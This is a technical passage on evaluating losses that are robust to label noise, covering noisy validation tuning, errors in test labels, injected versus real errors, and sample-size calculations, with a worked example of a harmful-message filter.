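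Papers report scores from different epochs. Zhang and Sabuncu used the epoch with the best noisy validation accuracy, Wang and colleagues the last epoch, and *ε-Softmax* the best one. Differences between their figures therefore reflect the choice of epoch as well as the loss. Methods for finding wrong labels have a similar problem, because small-loss selection relies on the loss at a single epoch. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) got the most consistent results by averaging each example's predicted probabilities over all epochs, then subtracting the labelled class's average from the highest average among the other classes.

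### Tuning without clean labels

Every method has settings to choose, such as the step size, the weight decay, q and k. Researchers who start from a clean dataset can choose the settings that score best on clean validation labels. Pickler and colleagues point out that an engineer could get such labels only by doing the labelling work that the robust method was supposed to save, so they tuned their own networks on noisy validation labels.

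Noisy validation labels make small differences in accuracy harder to detect. With ten classes and 40% uniform noise, a true difference of one point between two settings is measured as 0.56 points on average. On 5,000 validation images, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Comparing both settings on the same images cancels some of this error, but an engineer could still easily choose the worse of two settings that differ by a point.

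Co-teaching and its variants also need the noise rate, and LNMBench supplied them with the true rate of injected noise. Suppose the true rate is 20% and an engineer guesses 40%. The method then keeps 60% of the examples when 80% have correct labels, so it throws away at least a quarter of the correct ones. If the true rate is 40% and the guess is 20%, it keeps 80% when only 60% are correct, so at least a quarter of what it keeps is wrong. Pickler and colleagues gave every detection method the true rate and had it flag exactly that share of the dataset. This makes the comparison fair, but the scores are better than an engineer who doesn't know the rate could expect.

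Unequal tuning can produce a gain that doesn't come from the loss itself. Menon and colleagues chose most of their training settings to suit cross-entropy on clean labels, but chose τ from two values by validation accuracy at 60% noise. The new losses therefore had one setting tuned on noisy data, while the baseline had none. *Active Negative Loss* (2024) uses no weight decay for its own losses, but uses 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00001 on CIFAR-100 for the others. Weight decay also affects memorisation, so any gain may not come from the loss alone.

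Lemire Paquin and colleagues built on the public code for an earlier version of that loss and noticed that its developers had tuned an extra regularisation setting for their own method but had not tuned weight decay for the others. They therefore tuned weight decay separately for every loss, choosing from five values at 80% uniform noise, and left the step size untuned. They used the same settings on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. This avoided fitting the settings to the human labels, but settings chosen for 80% uniform noise may not suit labels of which 9% are wrong, and the mismatch could hurt some losses more than others.

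*crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete study of tuning on noisy labels alone. Its setting is learning from crowds, where several identified workers label each example and the method estimates how reliable each worker is. Herde, Lührs and colleagues surveyed 15 earlier studies, of which only two had tuned every method on every dataset and none reported tuning on noisy labels.

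Their own protocol covers 13 methods and 35 datasets, which are seven versions each of five collections of music, images and text that people had labelled:

1. Draw 50 combinations of settings for each method, spread evenly over the allowed ranges.
2. Split the noisy training data into five parts, and for each combination train five times, holding out a different part each time.
3. Score each combination on the held-out parts using only the workers' labels.
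4. Retrain with the best combination on all the training data from five random starting points, and measure accuracy on clean test labels.

They compared several ways of scoring in step 3. The simplest counts how often the network agrees with the majority vote. Others weight each worker by estimated reliability, or test how well the method predicts each worker's answers. Averaging the ranks from the other scores was the most dependable. For comparison, they also tuned on true labels and ran two kinds of default settings.

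All the methods did poorly with default settings, and tuning on noisy labels gave most of the improvement that tuning on true labels gave. On one version of the music data, where 72.5% of the labels were wrong, a method called trace-reg had a test error of 66.1% with settings that suited an ordinary classifier on clean labels, and 47.9% with settings chosen using noisy labels. Tuning also changed the rankings. On a set of news articles, the method that ranked first with default settings ranked fifth after tuning on clean labels, and the one that had ranked ninth ranked first. A benchmark that runs every method with its default settings therefore partly measures how well those settings suit the data.

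The study included no truncated loss, and its problem was easier than the usual one in several ways. Many examples had more than one label, so the votes cancelled some of the errors. The networks were also small, and for images and film reviews they ran on frozen features, which made 250 training runs per method and dataset practical. A single CIFAR-10 run in Mizrahi and colleagues' replication took about five and a half hours, so 250 runs would take about 1,400 hours for one loss at one noise rate. Herde and colleagues cite a proof that noisy validation remains reliable under class-dependent noise if the correct label is the most common one for each class, and a finding that localised, systematic errors can make it misleading.

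The same idea can be applied with less computation. *Label Noise* trains only a linear classifier on frozen features, and uses cross-validation on noisy labels to choose the regularisation strength and the number of training steps. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses a noisy 10% of the training set to search for the step size that suits cross-entropy, though it reuses the result for some related datasets. With one pre-trained network, the search chose a step size 2.5 times as large for CIFAR-100N as for the worst labels of CIFAR-10N, even though about 40% of the labels are wrong in both. A fixed step size would have put cross-entropy at a disadvantage on at least one of them.

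### Errors in the test labels

Test labels, treated as correct so far, also contain errors. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated how many in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). A program flagged suspicious labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, and paid workers checked them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches. It was about 0.5% for CIFAR-10, and nearly 6% for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These are minimum estimates because nobody checked the labels that the program had not flagged.

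Later audits found similar error rates elsewhere, such as the 2.3% in *Noisy Ostracods*. In 2024, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, contained errors. Some of these errors are badly worded questions rather than wrong answers.

The effect on a measured gain depends on whether the test errors have anything to do with the models' errors. Take a test with two classes in which a share e of the labels are wrong, independently of what the models answer. A model with true accuracy a then scores

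(1 − e)a + e(1 − a) = e + (1 − 2e)a,

because it scores a point when it is right and the label is right, and also when both are wrong. Subtracting the scores of two models removes the first term, so the test multiplies every gain by 1 − 2e. With e = 6% the factor is 0.88. If cross-entropy has a true accuracy of 90% and a robust loss 92%, they score 85.2% and 86.96%, and the true gain of 2.0 points reads as 1.76. With ten classes and uniform errors, the factor is 1 − 10e/9, or 0.933, and the gain reads as 1.87. Independent errors shrink all differences alike, so on average they leave the order of the methods unchanged.

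Errors that the models share with the test labels can reverse the models' ranking. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 examples in a two-class test set have wrong labels, and the same annotators labelled the training data. A network trained with cross-entropy has learned some of the annotators' errors and repeats the wrong label on 360 of the 600, while a network trained with a robust loss repeats it on only 240.

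| Loss | Right answers on the 9,400 correctly labelled examples | Right answers on the 600 mislabelled examples | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 8,650 | 240 | 88.9% | 90.1% |
| Robust loss | 8,730 | 360 | 90.9% | 89.7% |

The robust loss is 2.0 points better but appears 0.4 points worse. With two classes and 6% of test labels wrong, the measured gain equals the true gain plus 0.12 times the change in how often the network's predictions match the wrong labels. Here that rate falls by 20 points, which subtracts 2.4 from the gain. A fall of about 17 points is enough to cancel a true gain of 2.0.

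The bias can also inflate the gain from a robust loss. Truncation can make a network repeat a common mistake more often, as with the blurred foxes. If the test set also labels those foxes "dog", a network trained with a truncated loss is marked correct for calling them dogs. If the figures in the table were swapped, so that the network trained with the robust loss repeated 360 wrong labels and the one trained with cross-entropy repeated 240, a robust loss with no true gain would appear to gain 2.4 points.

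Northcutt and colleagues found signs that larger networks learn labelling errors shared by the training and test data of real benchmarks. Larger networks did better than smaller ones on the original test labels, but smaller networks often did better on the mislabelled images once people had corrected the labels. With all the labels corrected, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet if originally mislabelled images made up a somewhat larger share of the test set. The same bias affects validation sets, and Goswami and colleagues warn that wrong labels can invalidate the usual ways of choosing between models.

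The size of this bias depends on how the test labels were made. Wei and colleagues tested on the original CIFAR-10 test labels, not on new ones from their workers, so the workers' habits could not inflate a score. In the text datasets in *LANE*, the same annotators labeled the training and test sets, so a gain of one or two points there could be larger or smaller than it looks.

Two models can be compared without the expense of relabelling a whole test set, because only the examples on which they disagree need to be rechecked. Where both give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the example does not affect the difference in their accuracy. If two networks disagree on 800 of 10,000 test images, experts can measure the true gain on that test set exactly by checking those 800 without knowing which network gave which answer.

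## What an injection experiment can and cannot show

If a team tunes its baseline properly, chooses which epoch's model to test without using clean labels, and tests on correct labels, the gain it reports is sound. But the team measured that gain on one dataset, after a program had added errors of a chosen kind at a chosen rate. An engineer with another dataset wants to know the gain on the errors already in it. To expect the same gain, the engineer has to assume that the added errors resemble the natural ones, that the noise rates are close, and that nearly all the labels in the team's dataset were correct before the program added errors.

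### What added errors are good for

The strongest argument for injection is that experimenters know the type and place of every error they add. *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking* (2026) tests programs that rank maps of buildings by how many errors they contain. Because the errors were added deliberately, the experimenters can count how many each program finds. The paper concedes that artificial errors miss much of the complexity of real ones, and leaves transfer to real data for later work. Wei and colleagues note that results on natural errors are hard to compare because teams differ in computing power, image processing and extra clean data.

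Injection also lets researchers raise the error rate until a method fails, whereas a real dataset has one set of errors at one rate. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) tested algorithms that decide which labels people should recheck first. The algorithms' rankings began to deteriorate when class-dependent noise passed 50%, because for some classes the correct label was no longer the most common one.

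Injecting wrong labels at controlled rates can also test an explanation. DINOv3, a method of pre-training image networks without labels, had done well on chest X-ray collections with unreliable labels, perhaps only because it tolerated wrong labels better. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) tested this on a collection with better labels. It corrupted the training labels at rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, kept the original labels as a 0% arm, and left the test labels alone. If tolerance were the explanation, DINOv3's lead over older pre-training should widen as the rate rises. This prediction concerns the direction of the change, so the test is useful even if the sizes of the gains are unrealistic.

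### The kind of error

*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) compared real and artificial errors at the same rate. Its dataset has 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace where sellers categorize their own products. Of these titles, 15% were in the wrong category. The correct categories came from customer complaints and in-house experts.

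The team also made four versions of the correctly labelled data, each with 15% of the labels changed to wrong ones. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on every version and tested it on correct labels. Early-learning regularisation, which keeps a network's predictions close to its early ones, did best on the three versions where the errors depended on the class.

| Errors | Cross-entropy | Points lost to the errors | Gain from early-learning regularisation |
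|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | | 0.0 |
| Uniform | 72.0% | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Next category in the list | 71.9% | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Neighbouring category in the product tree | 71.8% | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Categories that a classifier confuses | 70.8% | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Sellers' own errors | 63.7% | 11.1 | 0.0 |

The sellers' errors did almost four times as much damage as uniform ones, and the gain disappeared. None of the nine methods, including a clipped cross-entropy that filters out high-loss examples, did noticeably better than plain cross-entropy on these errors, even though Rączkowska and colleagues tuned them on both kinds of error, using their knowledge of which validation labels were right. The dataset may exaggerate the contrast. Its correctly labelled products are popular items, while the mislabelled ones came from complaints and clean-ups and may be harder to classify in any case.

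The artificial versions were still useful for rejecting methods. Co-teaching+ scored 2.0 to 3.1 points below cross-entropy on all four, and self-paced learning, which starts with the low-loss examples, scored 3.6 to 5.2 points below it on the three class-dependent ones. Both also scored below cross-entropy on the sellers' errors, by 2.7 and 4.6 points respectively, so rejecting them after the artificial experiment would have been correct.

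Rejecting a method because it fails an injection experiment is less safe when the artificial errors are harder for it than the real ones. In the original CIFAR-N study, co-teaching did worse than cross-entropy on matched synthetic errors but better on human ones. Uniform noise at a known rate is a fairer first test because it is the easiest case for most of these methods, and there is little reason to use a method that fails it.

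Injected noise still differs from real noise when it matches the transition matrix as well as the rate. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) studies named entity recognition, in which a program marks the names in a text and classifies each as a person, a place, an organisation or something else. It provides six sets of real labels for the same 5,885 news sentences, and a corrected set. For each real set, the researchers also made an artificial one, using the true frequencies at which each class had been mislabelled as each other class.

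Training on the original expert labels, which had an error rate of 5.5%, lowered the F1 score on clean test labels from 94.0 to 89.8. Training on the artificial version, which had an error rate of 5.9%, lowered it only to 93.7. The artificial experiment alone would have suggested that errors at this rate lower the score by 0.3 points, but the real ones lowered it by 4.2. Nearly three-quarters of the experts' errors gave a name the wrong type, and experts probably repeat such mistakes consistently enough for a network to learn them.

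Across the six sets, real errors did 2.5 points more damage on average than artificial ones. But on labels that came from hand-written rules, the artificial version did 2.8 points more damage.

Label errors concentrated in one group can do a lot of damage even at low rates. Jackson and colleagues corrupted 15 tables of medical, financial and social records in two ways: by flipping labels at random, and by flipping them mostly in one direction for a single group, such as patients in poverty. With random flips, boosted decision trees designed for noisy labels lost only a little performance even at a 40% noise rate. With biased flips, a 7% rate cut a ResNet's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) by 4.4% on average. The two results come from different models, so they don't show how much worse biased flips are, but they do suggest that a noise rate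 predicts little without a description of the errors.

### The rate, and the price of robustness

Most published gains were measured at noise rates of 20% or more, and gains under uniform noise generally grow with the rate. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) trained at 11 noise strengths from 0 to 1.0 and reported a single average error for each method. Only the lowest two or three strengths are typical of ordinary datasets, so the average mostly reflects conditions an engineer will rarely meet.

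A robust loss gives less weight to some correct labels as well as to wrong ones, so it can do worse than cross-entropy when few labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10 without added errors, Hu and Ma measured 90.4% accuracy for cross-entropy, 89.3% for Lq and 75.2% for normalised cross-entropy. With 20% uniform noise, Lq was 12.4 points ahead of cross-entropy.

Lq lost 1.1 points at an error rate of 0% and gained 12.4 at 20%, so a straight line between the two would predict a gain of about 3 points at 6%. The same paper's mildest class-dependent setting, where Lq gained 1.3 points, makes about 5% of all labels wrong if it alters the usual five classes. The estimated gain at a realistic rate could therefore be 1.3 points or about 3, depending on the kind of error. The relationship may not be smooth either, since Goswami and colleagues found that adding errors sometimes improved a classifier, which they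 attribute to a regularising effect.

Robust methods do not always lower performance on clean labels. Symmetric cross-entropy and active negative loss beat cross-entropy on the unaltered CIFAR-10 labels by 0.8 and 1.4 points, respectively. But on the clean sentences in NoiseBench, three of the six robust methods lowered F1 by more than a point, including BOND, which lowered it by 4.1.

### Errors that were there already

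The "clean" labels that experimenters corrupt contain natural errors, and the added ones mix with them. If a share η₀ of two-class labels is already wrong and a program flips a share r at random, the new noise rate is

η₀(1 − r) + (1 − η₀)r = η₀ + r(1 − 2η₀).

The first term counts the old errors that survive. The program puts the rest of them right by accident.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* uses four classifiers to label damaged images. To separate the difficulty added by the damage from the difficulty the images already had, the benchmark's "clean-start" version keeps only images that all four classified correctly before the damage. For mild frost, this cut the noise rate from 10.1% to 2.8%, so at least seven in ten of the errors that seemed to come from frost were on images that at least one classifier had already got wrong.

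The restriction made less difference at high rates. With moderate pixel noise, co-teaching trailed ordinary training by 15.7 points in the full version and 12.3 points in the clean-start version, so the original difficulty of the images explains little of its failure there.

### A filter with 6,000 wrong labels

Suppose a team trains a safety filter to sort messages into harmful and harmless, using 100,000 labeled messages. Of these, 10,000 are truly harmful, but the raters missed 3,000 of them and marked 3,000 harmless messages as harmful, so 6% of the labels are wrong. To find out whether a truncated loss would help, the team flips 20% of the labels at random and compares the truncated loss with cross-entropy.

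| | Original labels | After 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 6,000 | 23,600 |
| Wrong labels that the raters made | 6,000 | 4,800 |
| Messages labelled harmful | 10,000 | 26,000 |
| Share of those that are harmful | 70% | 24% |

The experiment now tests a filter with 23.6% wrong labels, four out of five of which the program made. The flips also changed the problem being tested, because they turned 18,000 "harmless" labels into "harmful" ones, far more than the original number of "harmful" labels. The X-ray experiment reduced this effect by flipping negative labels at only a quarter of the rate for positive ones. But for a condition that 5% of images show, its 40% setting would still make about three in four positive labels wrong.

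Flipping labels also changes the case for truncation. If the loss drops 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones, nearly two-thirds of the labels it drops from the original data are correct, compared with only about a quarter after the flips. The 90% figure is generous for the raters' errors, because a network can learn them as a pattern.

A better version of the study injects errors at several rates and includes an arm with none. The team trains with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels flipped, which by the formula gives noise rates of 6.0%, 10.4%, 14.8%, 23.6% and 41.2%. Only the 0% arm measures the gain on the raters' errors. The others check that the loss works as designed and show where it stops working. If the truncated loss gains 8 points at 20% flips and 0.1 points at 0%, the expected gain for the filter is 0.1 points. Extrapolating from the higher rates to zero flips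 would be a mistake, because the slope of that curve reflects the program's errors, not the raters'.

Cross-entropy needs as much tuning as the truncated loss, repeated at every noise level. Rolnick and colleagues found that the best step size for plain training fell as the noise rose. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, training at the step size that was best for clean labels became unstable once they added errors. If a team kept that step size for its cross-entropy baseline, the baseline would look worse and worse as the team flipped more labels, and readers would wrongly attribute the difference to the truncated loss.

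### Bringing the errors closer to the real ones

The team can also replace the random flips with errors like those of its own raters:

1. Draw 1,000 messages labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled harmless, and have careful reviewers label them again without seeing the first label.
2. Count the disagreements, which should come to about 300 in the first group and 33 in the second, and scale them up to the whole dataset to estimate the transition matrix T.
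3. Apply T to the recorded labels with a random number generator, as if the raters had made a second pass.

This raises the noise rate from 6% to 10% and leaves about 10,000 messages labelled harmful, as before.

With 33 errors among 1,000 messages, the true share of errors could easily be a percentage point higher or lower, so the raters may have missed anywhere from about 22% to 36% of the harmful messages. Hendrycks and colleagues get more information from a small trusted sample. They train a classifier on the unchecked labels, run it on the trusted examples, and average the probabilities it gives each label within each true class. Counting only its top answers would discard how confident it was. When they used both kinds of estimate for loss correction on CIFAR-10, the average error was 6.9% with averaged probabilities and 14.2% with counts.

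Estimating T without any checked labels is riskier. Zhu and colleagues, whose Docta program audits safety data by comparing the labels of similar texts, estimated that 29.7% of the non-toxic comments in Civil Comments and 77.3% of the toxic ones were labelled toxic. At those rates, at least 29.7% of all comments would be labelled toxic, whatever the true mix, but only about 9% are. Unless the team estimated T on a rebalanced sample, the estimate can't be right, and using it to inject noise would label far too many harmless comments toxic.

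Double-labelling also becomes impractical with many classes. Allegro's categories would need a matrix with 32 million entries. Even a perfect matrix leaves out which examples people get wrong, as the expert labels in NoiseBench show. To keep that information, experimenters can draw each image's label from the answers that many people gave for that image. *Active label cleaning* did this with CIFAR-10H, which records the spread of human answers for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. It raised the noise rate by flattening the spread. With a common flattening formula, answers split 90 to 10 become 75 to 25. Ambiguous images still get most of the errors, but few datasets have enough answers per example to use this method.

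The double-labelled sample also contains about 333 errors that the raters made, so the team can compare, at no extra cost, how the truncated loss treats those and the injected ones. If it drops nine in ten of the random flips but only three in ten of the raters' mistakes, the gain in the 20% arm won't carry over to the raters' errors. Pickler and colleagues propose measuring the share of wrong labels that remains after a method has flagged as many examples as there are errors. Random flagging leaves 94% of them at a noise rate of 6% and 76% at 23.6%, so each score needs to be compared with the result of random flagging at the same noise rate.

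### Original and corrected labels side by side

The most direct design dispenses with injection. A team corrects the labels of the training examples, or of a large part of them, and trains on both the original and the corrected labels for the same inputs. Cross-entropy then shows how much accuracy the errors cost, and the robust loss shows how much of that it recovers:

share recovered = (robust loss on original labels − cross-entropy on original labels) / (cross-entropy on corrected labels − cross-entropy on original labels).

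Suppose the filter trained with cross-entropy reaches 93.0% accuracy on the original labels and 95.0% on the corrected ones, and the truncated loss reaches 93.6% on the original ones. The truncated loss has then recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. The team should also train the truncated loss on the corrected labels. If it beats cross-entropy there too, for example by 0.3 points, half of its 0.6-point gain has nothing to do with wrong labels. The recovered share also becomes meaningless when wrong labels reduce accuracy very little, because the denominator is then mostly random variation.

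Two of the studies above published enough results for this calculation. On the Allegro titles, early-learning regularisation recovered 31% of the lost accuracy when the errors followed a classifier's confusions, and 0.1% when sellers had made them. The next table gives the same calculation for NoiseBench. Self-refinement, which trains one copy of a network on labels that another copy proposes, was the best of the six methods on average. Perfect selection means training only on the sentences without errors, which is possible only because the team knows the correct labels.

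| Source of the labels | Wrong | F1 points lost | Recovered by self-refinement | Recovered by perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 4.2 | −7% | 11% |
| Crowd, right answer if anyone gave it | 15.3% | 7.3 | 24% | 70% |
| Crowd, majority vote | 36.6% | 23.5 | −9% | 66% |
| Lists of known names | 31.3% | 23.2 | 22% | 53% |
| Hand-written rules | 40.4% | 28.1 | 13% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 31.4 | 6% | 42% |

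In the first row, where the noise rate is close to the filter's, even perfect selection recovers only 0.5 of the 4.2 points. This is discouraging for truncation, because perfect selection is the best it can do. The dropped sentences probably contain the names that experts tended to mislabel, so the network learns little about those names from the remaining sentences. Dropping a whole sentence for one error also discards its correct labels, which would not happen in a filter with one label per message. On the crowd labels with 15.3% errors, perfect selection recovered 70% of the lost points, so better selection could help a lot on some data. Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried stopping at the epoch that scored best on the clean test set, which gained only 0.7 points on average.

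Zhu and colleagues also trained on original and corrected labels, and the gain they measured depended heavily on the test labels. On BeaverTails, training on the corrected labels instead of the original ones raised BERT's score by only 0.4 points on the test texts where both sets of labels agree. But its score rose from 88.4% when trained and tested on the original labels to 92.1% when trained and tested on the corrected ones. This 3.7-point gain includes the effect of test labels that the same program had made more consistent, so people would have to freshly check a test set to determine which gain is nearer the truth. Ma and colleagues did not compare original with corrected labels, which is one reason the reversal in their medical rankings is hard to interpret.

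### How large the test set has to be

Real gains are often around a point, and a small test set can't detect them. The size that a team needs depends on how often the two classifiers disagree. Let d be the share of test examples on which exactly one of them is right, and g the true gain, both as fractions. The number of examples needed is about

n = (1.96 · √d + 0.84 · √(d − g²))² / g².

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a gain or a loss when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size g. This is the calculation behind McNemar's test, the usual test for comparing two classifiers on the same examples.

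| Disagreement (d) | True gain (g) | Test examples | Of these, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 points | 780 | 31 |
| 4% | 1 point | 3,100 | 125 |
| 4% | 0.5 points | 12,600 | 500 |
| 10% | 1 point | 7,800 | 780 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many test examples. If the team instead tested each classifier on a separate set, and the classifiers' accuracies were 95% and 96%, it would need about 6,700 examples in each set.

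For the filter, if the two models disagree on 4% of messages, detecting a one-point gain takes about 3,100 messages. The reviewers have to check only the 125 or so on which the models disagree. If the gain is one point, they should side with the model trained with the truncated loss about 78 times and the one trained with cross-entropy about 47 times.

A filter's makers need to measure the share of harmful messages it catches as well as its accuracy. If one message in ten is harmful, the 3,100 messages include about 310 harmful ones. That is just enough to detect a change of five percentage points in the share caught, when the classifiers disagree on a tenth of the harmful messages. If one message in a hundred is harmful, detecting the same change takes about 31,000 messages, or a test set with extra harmful ones.

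The formula accounts for chance in the choice of test examples but not in training. Networks trained with the same loss from different starting points also differ in accuracy, so the team should train several with each loss. If accuracy has a standard deviation of half a point between runs, the average gain over five runs of each loss has a standard error of about 0.3 points. A one-point gain would stand out from this variation, but a half-point gain would not, however many messages the reviewers checked.
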